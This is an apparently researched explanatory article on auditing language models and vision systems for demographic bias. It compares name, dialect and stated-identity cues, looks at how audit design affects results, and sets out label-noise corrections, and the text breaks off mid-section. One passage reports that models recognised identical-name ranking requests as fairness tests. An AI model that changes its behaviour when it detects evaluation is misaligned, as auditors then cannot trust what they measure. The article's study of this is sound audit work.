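Audits of text cover age much less often than race or gender. The Civil Comments labels listed on Hugging Face cover gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability, but not age. AgentFairBench leaves age out because its profiles would have to state it, which is a different kind of signal from a name. Auditors also can't easily find age in what people write about themselves. *Who Makes Trends?* (2017) found age-related patterns in the profile descriptions of only 0.2% of the Twitter users it studied.

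The simplest way to signal age is to state it. Tamkin and colleagues gave age as a number from 20 to 100 in every prompt, including those that used names to signal race and gender. In the prompts with names, a larger effect for age than for race could partly reflect the clearer signal, because the model might not infer race from a name. A stated age may also produce a different response from an ordinary CV, where employers often have to work out age from clues such as a graduation year.

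First names can suggest age because naming fashions change. *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016) notes that most people with certain names are of similar ages. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) used birth records to test how small language models respond to this signal. The models filled gaps in sentences with either a popular name from the 1980s or one from the 2010s, and they generally chose the 1980s names.

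The experiment is weak evidence of age bias. People born in the 1980s are now in their late thirties or forties, while those born in the 2010s are children or teenagers, so the older name was the sensible choice for the sentence about someone celebrating a 45th birthday. The experiment also can't show how models treat people near retirement. An auditor could test that with names from the 1950s, but would first have to check that readers associate them with older people, since parents sometimes revive old names.

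## Do different signals of the same group give the same verdict on a language model?

An auditor who changes the name in a prompt usually wants to learn how the model treats the group that the name signals. Suppose a model advises a user called Tyrone to ask for a salary of $88,000, and a user called Scott with the same job offer to ask for $91,000. The auditor might conclude that the model undervalues Black people, but that conclusion rests on three assumptions.

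| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The name changed the answer | The model gives different answers to the same prompt anyway |
| The name stood for Black people | The model did not link the name to race, or responded to the class or age it also suggests |
| The result holds for the group, not only for the name | The gap shrinks or reverses when the user states his race or writes in a Black dialect |

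To find out whether a result holds for a group, an auditor has to signal the group in several ways and compare the results. Repeating the same prompt only shows how much the answers vary by chance, and asking raters only shows what a name signals to people.

### Four ways to signal that a user is Black

Tonneau and colleagues made this comparison with 14.8 million prompts. They started with 501 questions about health, salaries and the law, chosen so that the right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender, and multiplied them by varying details such as the job or the city. The models had to answer with yes, no or a number. The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using four kinds of cue:

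| Cue | How the prompt conveyed it |
|---|---|
| **Name** | A note in the model's memory with the user's first name, such as Tyrone |
| **Stated identity** | A note in the model's memory that the user is, for example, a Black male |
| **Dialogue history** | An earlier conversation between a model and an American from the group |
| **Dialect** | The question itself in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), such as "I done had unexplained weight loss" |

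For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They correlated these shifts across questions. The correlation between two cues is close to 1 if they raise and lower the same answers, and close to 0 if their effects are unrelated.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
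| Two collections of dialogue histories for the same race | 0.92 |
| Names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Dialogue history and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| **Same kind of cue, Black and White versions** | **0.98** |
| **Different kinds of cue for the same race** | **0.66** |

The name lists produced nearly identical shifts although they shared few names. An auditor who repeats her test with a second list will therefore probably get the same result, but she will learn little from this about users who reveal their race in other ways.

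Black and White users can get unequal answers even when the correlation is 0.98. If a model recommended exactly $2,000 less to every user with a Black name, the correlation between the two sets of shifts would be 1. Some of the similarity also comes from simply adding a memory note or an old conversation to the prompt, whoever it is about.

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue, in nine combinations of three models and three types of advice. In eight of the nine, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with margins of error that did not overlap. Cues also gave opposite results for women and men in eight of the nine combinations.

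Most of these reversals are small. The ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.08. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, they ranged from 0.96 with one cue to 1.02 with another. The model answered yes to roughly a third of the legal questions, so the gap was about one percentage point in either direction. In legal advice from Llama, the ratios ranged from 0.950 to 1.000, a reversal between a 5% disadvantage and practically no difference. Some cues had a million prompts for a single type of advice, enough to make even tiny gaps statistically significant.

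The paper also estimates that an audit with a single cue would get the direction of bias wrong in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. This overstates the problem, because it counts a cue as wrong if it showed no clear difference where most cues showed one. The estimate also assumes that the majority result is correct. Three of the seven or eight cues were lists of names, which nearly always agree with each other, so names strongly influenced the majority result. This may partly explain why names rarely departed from it, while dialect did so in six of the nine combinations.

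### Why the cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that some cues signal race to a model much more strongly than others. They showed each model the same prompts and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which each model classified the user as Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
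| **Stated identity** | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| **Dialect** | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| **Names, three lists** | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| **Dialogue history, two collections** | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

A model that treats Tyrone and Scott alike may not have linked either name to a race. The models that rated the names in AgentFairBench recognised the race of every one, but the names were stereotypical and appeared on their own. These ratings are also weak evidence of what affects a model's advice, since a model that guesses race when asked to may not do so when someone asks about a salary.

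The other explanation is that each cue changes more than the apparent race of the user. The dialogue histories raised the reading level of the prompts by about five school grades, while AAVE lowered it by more than half a grade. Reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and type of advice. The AAVE versions also used nicknames for some cities, such as Chi-Town for Chicago.

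A cue can affect a model's advice without any sign that the model has identified the user's race. OLMo never classified a writer of AAVE as Black, yet dialect produced its largest disparities. It recommended salaries 8% lower for people who wrote in AAVE than for people who wrote in standard English, and it was 8% more likely to advise the AAVE writers to seek medical care.

In most combinations, the race a model assigned to the user predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2, for example, recommended $1,239 more when it classified the user as Black rather than White, while the intended race made a difference of only $238. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour depends on their own inferences. But the models classified users as Black mainly when the prompt stated that they were. The $1,239 difference may therefore partly reflect the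 model's response to an explicit statement of race rather than to users it classified as Black from other cues.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found similar instability with seven models and a wider range of groups, including non-binary people and three age bands. They looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task with race, gender or age:

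| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Identity stated in the user's own message | 20 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation with a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Name in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | 1 of 24 |

With the same models and questions, stating the user's identity produced differences almost everywhere, while putting a name in the system prompt produced almost none. Older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. On two tasks, the gap between Black and White users reversed when the signal was conversations instead of stated identity.

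The answers themselves correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. An answer depends mostly on the question, so whole answers stay similar whatever the cue. The figures from Tonneau and colleagues are much lower because that team compared shifts in the answers, which isolate the cue's effect. The results for conversations are less certain than they look because Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and did not control their content. A difference between groups may therefore reflect what those few people happened to discuss.

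### How much comes from the audit itself?

How an audit asks its question might matter as much as the cue it uses to signal a group. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge appeals for financial aid. The models favoured minorities when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking appeals side by side. If this pattern is general, it could explain why earlier audits disagree.

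In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took profiles from AgentFairBench, added 40 names that signalled race and gender, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in groups of four.

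None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The models rated job applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names (margin of error 0.002 to 0.092). In the rankings, the gap was 0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060). Switching from rating to ranking did not detectably change how any group fared.

Only the order of the list had an effect that rivaled those of race and gender. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups. These estimates are too uncertain to say which effect is larger, so the paper's conclusion that verdicts reflect "audit construction more than demographic bias" is too strong. But an auditor who always listed the White applicant first could mistake the advantage of being first for racial bias.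 Vohra and Ravikiran avoided that by placing each race in each position equally often.

The researchers also nearly reported a bias that did not exist. When they reworded the rating instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names, because the schedule for this part of the test had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the apparent effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points.

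Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that they were hiding a racial preference. Otherwise identical applications are therefore of little use in a ranking test. When the applicants' qualifications also varied, the models described only 2% of requests as fairness tests.

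AgentFairBench made 34 comparisons across hiring, lending and triage, and White men's names scored lowest in the four hiring comparisons that were significant. The effect was small relative to the models' inconsistency. The standard deviation between groups was 16% to 31% of the standard deviation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

Morla and colleagues nearly published a much stronger claim. In an earlier draft, they found that the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups was about 2.4 times the gap between two runs of the same prompt, and they took this for substantial bias. But for random numbers that follow a bell curve, the average gap between the highest and lowest of six is already 2.25 times the average gap between two, so chance explained nearly all of the result.

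Small differences in scores can still matter if many applicants are close to the cut-off. In one of the four comparisons, Anthropic's Sonnet model advanced 50% of applicants with White men's names (24 of 48) and 65% of those with Black women's names (31 of 48). That fails the "four-fifths" test, a rule of thumb in US employment law that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. However, this is a difference of only seven decisions, and it was the only one of the 34 comparisons to fail. With five names per group, the benchmark can't separate the effect of the group from the effects of particular names. In another comparison, which narrowly missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest.

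### Pain ratings with stated identities and with names

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared two ways of indicating a patient's race and sex to a model, which were stating them and using a name. Human bias in pain treatment is well documented, and Black patients in the United States receive less treatment for pain than White patients. The researchers gave 17 models, some in several configurations, descriptions of patients in pain. Each model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid.

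Here the two cues led to nearly the same verdict. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction across the whole study. The table shows how much higher the models rated Black patients' pain than White patients' on 50 cases written by a clinician.

| | Stated identity | Name |
|---|---|---|
| **Configurations with higher ratings for Black patients** | 15 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
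| **Median difference, in points** | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Largest difference, in points** | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Six comparisons passed a less strict correction within a single configuration. All six used stated identities and favoured Black patients. Tamkin and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Claude 2.0, which favoured non-White people more when the prompt stated their race than when it used names. This may be because developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, but Young and Matthews did not test this explanation.

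The evidence on opioids is weaker. A smaller study of four models and six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%.

The audit also shows how much a result can depend on a single name. In the smaller study, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate the other groups' pain slightly higher than White men's. The study used two names for White men. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it too could be due to chance.

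In a pilot, when the description included the patient's own pain rating, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. The patient's race could hardly affect a copied rating, so an audit using such descriptions could miss bias completely.

### Does the model have an attitude to the group?

The results may conflict because these models respond to names, dialects and statements without having a single, stable attitude to Black people or any other group. Tonneau and colleagues favour this interpretation.

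A model may instead have a consistent bias that weak cues reveal only faintly. A name should then produce a smaller gap than a stated identity, but in the same direction. The reversals are evidence against this, as is OLMo's response to a dialect it never linked to Black users. But a small consistent bias could still exist, because many of the reversals are tiny and a cue's other features, such as its reading level, could shift the answers in the opposite direction.

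If the models have no stable attitude, an auditor can report only how a particular model responds to a particular cue in a particular task. For example, she could say that five models ranked job applicants with Black names at most about 0.05 positions below those with White names, but not that the models are biased against Black people or free of such bias. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users produce and publishing a separate result for each, because an average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

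Alternatively, each cue may measure a different and real harm. Someone who writes in AAVE and gets a lower salary recommendation is worse off, whether the model guessed her race or reacted to informal English. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models respond more favorably to a stated identity than to the same identity signaled indirectly. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaces stated identities with characteristics, such as wrinkles instead of an age. In one of its examples, Llama 3.1 8B gives the stereotypical answer even when the text contains evidence against it.

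What people talk about can have similar effects. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the topic, sentiment and language of earlier conversations predict a model's advice far better than its guesses about who the user is. Topics also differ between groups; women in the study, for instance, talked about travel more often than men. If a model gives worse advice after conversations about travel, more women than men will receive it, even if the model never infers anyone's gender.

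Under this reading, an auditor may claim that a model harms the people who produce the cue, such as users who write in AAVE, but she needs evidence that people write to models that way and that the cue makes the advice worse. A lower salary recommendation is probably worse, but it is less clear whether people benefit when a model more often tells them to see a doctor.

As with names, a claim about Black users as a whole also depends on how common each cue is. Suppose a model advises users to ask for $3,000 less if they write in AAVE and $1,000 more if they state that they are Black. If 10% of Black users write in AAVE, 2% state their race and nothing else differs, the model advises Black users to ask for $280 less on average. An audit that only stated the user's race would report a $1,000 advantage for Black users.

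The two readings are compatible, because a model with no attitude to Black people can still give worse advice to people who write in AAVE. The evidence of real harm is strongest for dialect, which produced some of the largest gaps, and much weaker for names, since the recent audits of hiring, lending, triage and pain found very small effects or none.

Researchers could test whether the effect of dialect is related to race by comparing AAVE with an informal dialect that people associate with White speakers. Tonneau and colleagues did not make this comparison, because such a dialect would also signal a region or a social class. If both dialects lowered the recommended salary equally, the model would probably be responding to informal English in general. Its developer would then need a different remedy, but the salary recommended for people who write in AAVE would be just as low.

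## What do wrong labels do to a measured disparity?

An auditor who invents job applicants chooses their names herself, but one who uses photographs or records of real people depends on labels, some of which will be wrong by whatever standard she has chosen. Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. Errors unrelated to the outcome make the gap between two groups look smaller than it is, and an auditor can often correct for them. Errors concentrated among the cases where the system failed can make a gap appear where none exists, even if they are very few.

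### Mistakes unrelated to the outcome

Suppose a test set has 1,000 people from each of two groups, and a face recognition system fails on 10% of group A and 2% of group B. Annotators mislabel 15% of each group as the other. Within each group, they are equally likely to mislabel people the system recognised and people it did not.

| | People | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, labelled A | 850 | 85 | 10% |
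| Group B, labelled A | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| **Everyone labelled A** | **1,000** | **88** | **8.8%** |
| Group B, labelled B | 850 | 17 | 2% |
| Group A, labelled B | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| **Everyone labelled B** | **1,000** | **32** | **3.2%** |

The auditor measures a gap of 5.6 percentage points instead of 8. To get the general rule, let a be the share of "A" labels that are right and b the share of "B" labels that are right. Each measured rate is then a mixture of the two true rates:

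measured rate for A = a × (true rate for A) + (1 − a) × (true rate for B)

measured rate for B = b × (true rate for B) + (1 − b) × (true rate for A)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

In the example, a and b are both 0.85, so the measured gap is 0.7 of the true gap. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues use the same rule in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) to train fairer models from unreliable labels. With labels like these, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points must keep the measured gap to at most 3.5 points.

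The formula uses the share of labels that are right, which depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on the annotators' accuracy. Suppose the test set has 10,000 people, only 1,000 of them from group A, and annotators still mislabel 15% of each group. They correctly label 850 people from group A, but they also label 1,350 people from group B as A. Only 39% of the "A" labels are right, compared with 98% of the "B" labels. Although the annotators are as accurate as before, the measured error rates are now 5.1% and 2.2%, and the gap shrinks to about 2.9 points.

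Real labels for small groups can have high error rates. Of the VA patients whom staff labelled American Indian or Alaska Native, 41% called themselves White. Even if every other label were right, the measured gap between that group and White patients would be about two fifths smaller than the true gap.

If a and b add up to 1, the labels contain no information and the measured gap is zero, so an auditor who labelled people at random would find no gap in any system. If the labels are better than random, this kind of error can't reverse the gap between two groups or create one. Apart from sampling error, the true gap is then at least as large as the measured one, so a small measured gap is weak evidence of equal treatment.

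The same thing can happen when software guesses race from names and addresses. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports a test in which Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of White applicants' when calculated with true race. The usual methods of estimating this ratio without race data all gave a figure closer to 100%. A lender that relied on them might decide there was nothing to investigate.

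### More than two groups

Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, give a formula for any number of groups. Let π(a) be group a's share of the data, p(a) its true error rate and c(a,g) the share of its members who receive label g. The bias in the measured rate for label g is:

bias(g) = [sum over all other groups a of π(a) × c(a,g) × (p(a) − p(g))] / [sum over all groups a, including g, of π(a) × c(a,g)]

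Each group whose members are wrongly labelled g moves the measured rate for g towards that group's own true rate, and a group with more such members has more weight.

With three or more groups, mislabelling can create a gap between two groups that the system treats alike, even if the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a system fails on 4% of White people, 4% of Latinos and 20% of Black people, with 1,000 people in each group. Annotators label 100 of the Black people Latino and make no other mistakes. If the system fails on 20 of those 100, the Latino label covers 1,100 people with 40 + 20 = 60 failures, a rate of 5.5%. The auditor would report that the system works worse for Latinos than for White people, although its true failure rate is 4% for both.

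The formula also shows that the bias cannot exceed the largest difference between the group's true error rate and another group's, multiplied by the number of people wrongly given the label and divided by the number rightly given it. For Latinos in this example, the limit is 16 × 100 / 1,000 = 1.6 points, slightly above the actual bias of 1.5.

Regulators often use regression, which estimates each group's effect on a price or decision while holding other factors constant. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that using guessed race makes each group's estimated effect a weighted mixture of several groups' true effects. It also gives conditions under which the estimated differences between groups shrink overall. The false gap between Latinos and White people is consistent with this result, because the spread across all three groups still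 shrinks in that example.

### Correcting the gap with a confusion matrix

An auditor who knows the confusion matrix can work backwards from the measured rates. In the first example, she observes 88 failures among people labelled A and 32 among those labelled B, and she knows that annotators mislabel 15% of each group. If x is the true number of failures in group A and y the number in group B, then:

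0.85x + 0.15y = 88

0.15x + 0.85y = 32

The only solution is x = 100 and y = 20. Each group has 1,000 people, so the true error rates are 10% and 2%.

Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues write the same calculation in matrix form, for any number of groups:

corrected rates = (Cᵀ)⁻¹ (τ × m) / π

C is the confusion matrix, with a row for each true group and a column for each label, and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. The vector τ holds each label's share of the data, m the measured error rates and π the true group shares. Multiplication of τ by m and division by π are entry by entry. In the example, τ × m is (0.044, 0.016). Multiplying this by the inverse of Cᵀ gives (0.05, 0.01), and dividing by the true group shares, both 0.5, gives corrected error rates of 10% and 2%.

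The correction magnifies random error along with the gap. With 1,000 people per group, the measured gap of 5.6 points has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. The correction divides both figures by 0.7, so the auditor gets a gap of 8 points with a margin of about 3. She would need roughly twice as many faces to get back to the original margin. If annotators mislabelled 45% of each group, she would divide by 0.1, and a margin of 2 points would become 20. If they mislabelled 50%, the two equations would be identical and have no unique solution.

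This calculation assumes she knows the confusion matrix exactly. Suppose she estimated it by asking 200 people from each group for their own labels and found 15% mislabelled. The true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%, so the corrected gap could be between 7.0 and 9.3 points. More groups make the problem worse. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues give the example of four ethnicities, two genders and four age classes, which make 32 combined groups. The confusion matrix would then have 1,024 cells, many based on a few people or none.

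### Mistakes that depend on the outcome

The analysis so far assumes that, within each group, the label is unrelated to whether the system failed. If the two are related, the labelling error is called differential, and it can distort the measured disparity far more.

Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and fails on 5% of each group. Annotators wrongly label 25 of the 50 people it failed on in group A as members of group B, and label everyone else correctly.

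| | People | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled A** | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| **Labelled B** | 1,025 | 75 | 7.3% |

The auditor would conclude that the system is nearly three times as likely to fail on group B. The labels are right for 98.75% of people, so a publisher could truthfully call them highly accurate.

The usual correction does not help. It uses the overall confusion matrix, which shows that annotators mislabelled 2.5% of group A and nobody in group B, and it would change the measured rates only to 2.6% and 7.4%. The auditor would need separate confusion matrices for failures and successes. The one for failures would show that half of group A's failures had the wrong label, and she could then recover the correct count of 50 failures in each group.

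Blurred photographs could easily cause such errors. The system fails on a blurred face, and an annotator who can't make it out picks the group she sees most often. If that is group B, blurred faces from group B get the right label by luck, while those from group A are labelled as group B and the system's failures on them are counted under group B. Darkness, extreme poses and partly hidden faces could have the same effect. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues assume that labelling errors are unrelated to the system's performance, but they also say that lighting, pose and resolution lead software to give one person different labels in different photographs. Those conditions also make faces harder to recognise, so the assumption is doubtful in the audits they have in mind.

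In audits of gender classifiers, the annotator's label counts as the correct answer, so mistakes that the annotator and the classifier share are not counted as errors. Suppose a classifier takes 100 of 1,000 women for men and 20 of 1,000 men for women. Annotators also take 30 of those 100 women for men, perhaps because of their short hair. The classifier's 30 mistakes then count as correct answers about men. The measured error rate is 7.2% for women and 1.9% for men, so the gap falls from 8 percentage points to 5.3.

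When race is guessed from an address, the neighbourhood can affect both the label and the outcome. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, illustrate this with an extreme lender that approves every applicant from a rich neighbourhood and rejects every applicant from a poor one:

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Approved | Label given to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
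| **Rich neighbourhood** | 70 | 30 | 100% | Advantaged |
| **Poor neighbourhood** | 30 | 70 | 0% | Disadvantaged |

The lender approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. Measured with the guessed labels, the gap is 100 points. If the same number of labelling mistakes were unrelated to approval, the measured gap would be 16 points.

Xin and colleagues looked for this problem in real data by linking North Carolina voters' self-reported race with the car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. Errors in guessed race varied with a ZIP code's racial composition and its social and economic conditions. The errors were still related to premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors, so guessed race could make a disparity look either smaller or larger. Earlier studies they review also found both underestimates and overestimates. An auditor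 who knows only that her labels are imperfect therefore can't assume that the true gap is larger than the one she measured.

### Correct by which standard?

A confusion matrix compares a dataset's labels with reference labels, so a correction based on it can only move the measured disparity towards the one those reference labels would give. If the reference is self-reported race, the corrected figure estimates the disparity by self-reported race. If the reference is the judgement of the recruiters who read the applications, it estimates the disparity by the race that recruiters perceive. The calculation works with either reference, so it can't show which concept of race the audit needs.

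The correction can also go wrong when the reference is self-reported but the discrimination depends on perception. In a version of the earlier shop software example, 1,000 customers identify as Black and 1,000 do not. Guards would see 800 of the first group and none of the second as Black, and the annotators label every customer as the guards would.

| | Flagged, Black | Flagged, not Black | Gap in points |
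|---|---|---|---|
| **By perceived label** | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| **By self-report** | 26% | 10% | 16 |
| **By perceived label, "corrected" to self-report** | 30% | 6% | 24 |

The correction should have lowered the gap from 20 points to 16, but it raised the gap to 24 because it relies on a false assumption. It assumes that, among the 1,000 customers who identify as Black, the software flags the 200 who don't look Black to guards as often as the 800 who do. The software actually flags those 200 much less often, because it learned from people who judged customers by sight. Whenever a system responds to perceived identity in this way, mismatches between perceived labels and self-reports are related to the outcome.

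In such a case, an auditor who wants the gap by self-reported race has to ask at least some of the customers their race and record whether the software flagged each person she asked. If she wants the gap by perceived race, and her annotators perceive customers' race as the guards do, the measured gap needs no correction.

### Leaving out the disputed faces

Discarding faces on which annotators disagree, as some datasets do, can also distort the gap between groups. Suppose the system fails on 10% of group A and 2% of group B, and annotators dispute more faces from group A:

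| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear faces** | 800, with 40 failures | 950, with 15 failures |
| **Disputed faces** | 200, with 60 failures | 50, with 5 failures |
| **Error rate, all faces** | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| **Error rate, clear faces only** | 5.0% | 1.6% |

The gap falls from 8 to 3.4 points, even though every remaining label is correct, because the auditor has removed the people on whom the system performs worst. Most of them belong to the group on which it already performs poorly.

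Leaving out people whose race is uncertain can exaggerate a measured disparity. Chen and colleagues took about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race and guessed each applicant's race from the racial composition of their census tract. They labelled an applicant only if the probability of one race exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 left out 6.5% of applicants, and a threshold of 0.9 left out 63%. The measured gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones were larger than those found with self-reported race, and raising the threshold generally widened them further. A high threshold keeps only the Black applicants who live in overwhelmingly Black tracts, and lenders approved them less often than Black applicants elsewhere.

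*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examined disparities calculated from health records before some patients' race was recorded. Even within this one dataset, the size and direction of the error varied with the racial groups compared, the health outcome and the geographic scale.

Auditors can keep uncertain cases by splitting each person's count between groups. If two of three annotators label a face Latino and one labels it White, the face counts as two thirds of a Latino person and one third of a White person. Dong and Wang recommend using scores this way instead of assigning each person to one category. The scores must be calibrated, meaning that about two thirds of the faces with that vote are Latino by the reference label. In a test reported in *ℓBISG* (2026), averaging probabilities instead of picking the most likely race cut the average error in estimates of a population's racial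 composition from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0.

Splitting each person between racial groups according to their estimated probability of belonging to each works less well for measuring disparities. If every applicant in a tract counts as half Black and half White, the method can't detect a lender favouring White applicants within that tract. Chen and colleagues show that the method gives the right gap if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same estimated probabilities. In the mortgage data, most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so the method underestimated the gap.

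A more cautious approach is to report the error rate for the disputed faces separately and then calculate how much those faces could change the measured gap. In the example, the auditor doesn't know which group each of the 250 disputed faces belongs to, but she knows that the system failed on 65 of them. If those 65 faces all belong to group A and the other 185 to group B, the error rates are 12.1% for A and 1.3% for B. If the 65 all belong to group B and the other 185 to group A, the rates are 4.1% for A and 7.9% for B. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 10.8 points against group A to 3.8 points against group B, a range that the 3.4-point gap among the clear faces doesn't show.

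### When nobody knows the confusion matrix

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate limits on the disparity for a common problem in lending. One dataset has applicants' addresses and outcomes, another has addresses and race, and the auditor can't match individuals between them. They prove that she generally can't determine the exact disparity, however many applicants the datasets include, but only the range of disparities consistent with both.

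Suppose a county has 60 White and 40 Black applicants, and lenders approve 70 of the 100. Between 10 and 40 of the approved applicants must be Black, because only 60 applicants are White and only 40 are Black. If 10 are Black, lenders approved every White applicant and a quarter of the Black applicants, a gap of 75 percentage points in favor of White applicants. If 40 are Black, lenders approved every Black applicant and half of the White applicants, a gap of 50 points in favor of Black applicants.

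Segregation narrows the range of possible gaps, because an address reveals more about a person's race. Suppose one county has 95 White and 5 Black applicants, with 80 approvals, and another has 5 White and 95 Black applicants, with 50 approvals. Lenders must have approved between 75 and 85 of the 100 White applicants and between 45 and 55 of the 100 Black applicants. The gap is therefore between 20 and 40 percentage points, so the auditor can be sure, without knowing any individual's race, that White applicants were approved at a higher rate.

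Kallus and colleagues used county, income or both to stand in for race in a sample of 14,903 real mortgage applications. Every range they calculated contained the true gap, but all the ranges were fairly wide and included zero. In a study of doses of the drug warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and produced narrow ranges.

The same method could work for photographs if the auditor had a second dataset with both annotators' votes and self-reports, but it would often give wide ranges when failures are rare. For example, 1,000 faces might get the same votes, with 950 of the people in group A and 50 in group B. If the system fails on 50 of those faces, group B's failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

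Newer methods narrow the range by adding assumptions. Xin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Elzayn and colleagues that puts bounds on the size of racial disparities in US tax audits, and BIRDiE, a method by McCartan and colleagues that uses surnames to produce a single corrected estimate. BIRDiE assumes that among people of the same race and area, with the same other recorded characteristics, surname is unrelated to the outcome. That may be reasonable when the decision is made without seeing the name, but it is much less reasonable for CV screening, where a recruiter may react to the name itself.

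For a dataset of faces without self-reports, an auditor can at least test how far her conclusion depends on the labels. Suppose she has measured error rates of 8.8% and 3.2%, with 1,000 people under each label. If she assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to failures and equally common in two equal groups, the true gap depends on how common they are:

| People mislabelled in each group | True gap in points |
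|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6 |
| 5% | 6.2 |
| 10% | 7.0 |
| 15% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 9.3 |
| 25% | 11.2 |

The table can't go above about 27%, because group B's true error rate would then have to be negative. On these assumptions, the true gap is therefore at most 12 points. In every row, it is at least as large as the gap she measured.

She should then stop assuming that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the system's failures, and work out how many mislabelled failures could account for the whole gap. If 30 of the 88 failures labelled A belonged to group B, both groups would have an error rate of about 6%. Thirty mistakes among 2,000 people is a rate of 1.5%, well within what careful annotators might produce. But the system failed on only 120 people, so she can have several new annotators relabel them all, or look for other pictures of the same people. She should mix in some faces that the system recognised,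 without telling the annotators which are which, so that she can compare the labelling errors among failures and successes.

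## Can a model replace the human annotators?

An auditor can ask people to relabel 120 failures, but can't ask them to label everyone in a web-scale dataset. LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images used to train image models, contains about 200 million pictures of people large enough to label. If three annotators each spent five seconds on every picture, the work would take more than 800,000 hours. Audits of image generators are smaller, but each new model needs a new audit, often with tens of thousands of faces. Audits of both datasets and generators therefore rely mostly on labels inferred by a model.

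Most of these labels trace back to human votes. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) examined how truncation, a setting that makes generated faces look better but less varied, affects their racial mix. They trained a classifier on FairFace's crowd labels and some generated faces to sort people into Black, White and everyone else. It was 84% accurate, which they considered good enough to stand in for crowd workers, and they ran it on 110,000 generated faces. Truncation increased the share of whichever group already dominated the training data.

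The 84% measures only how well the classifier's labels match the annotators' labels. When new workers labelled 1,000 FairFace pictures, their answers matched the dataset's labels only 76% of the time, even with its seven races merged into three groups. The result about truncation is still credible, because crowd workers also labelled smaller samples directly. In those samples, strong truncation cut the share of Black faces from 4% to 0%.

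### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used models instead of crowd workers to create the training labels. They labelled race in five steps:
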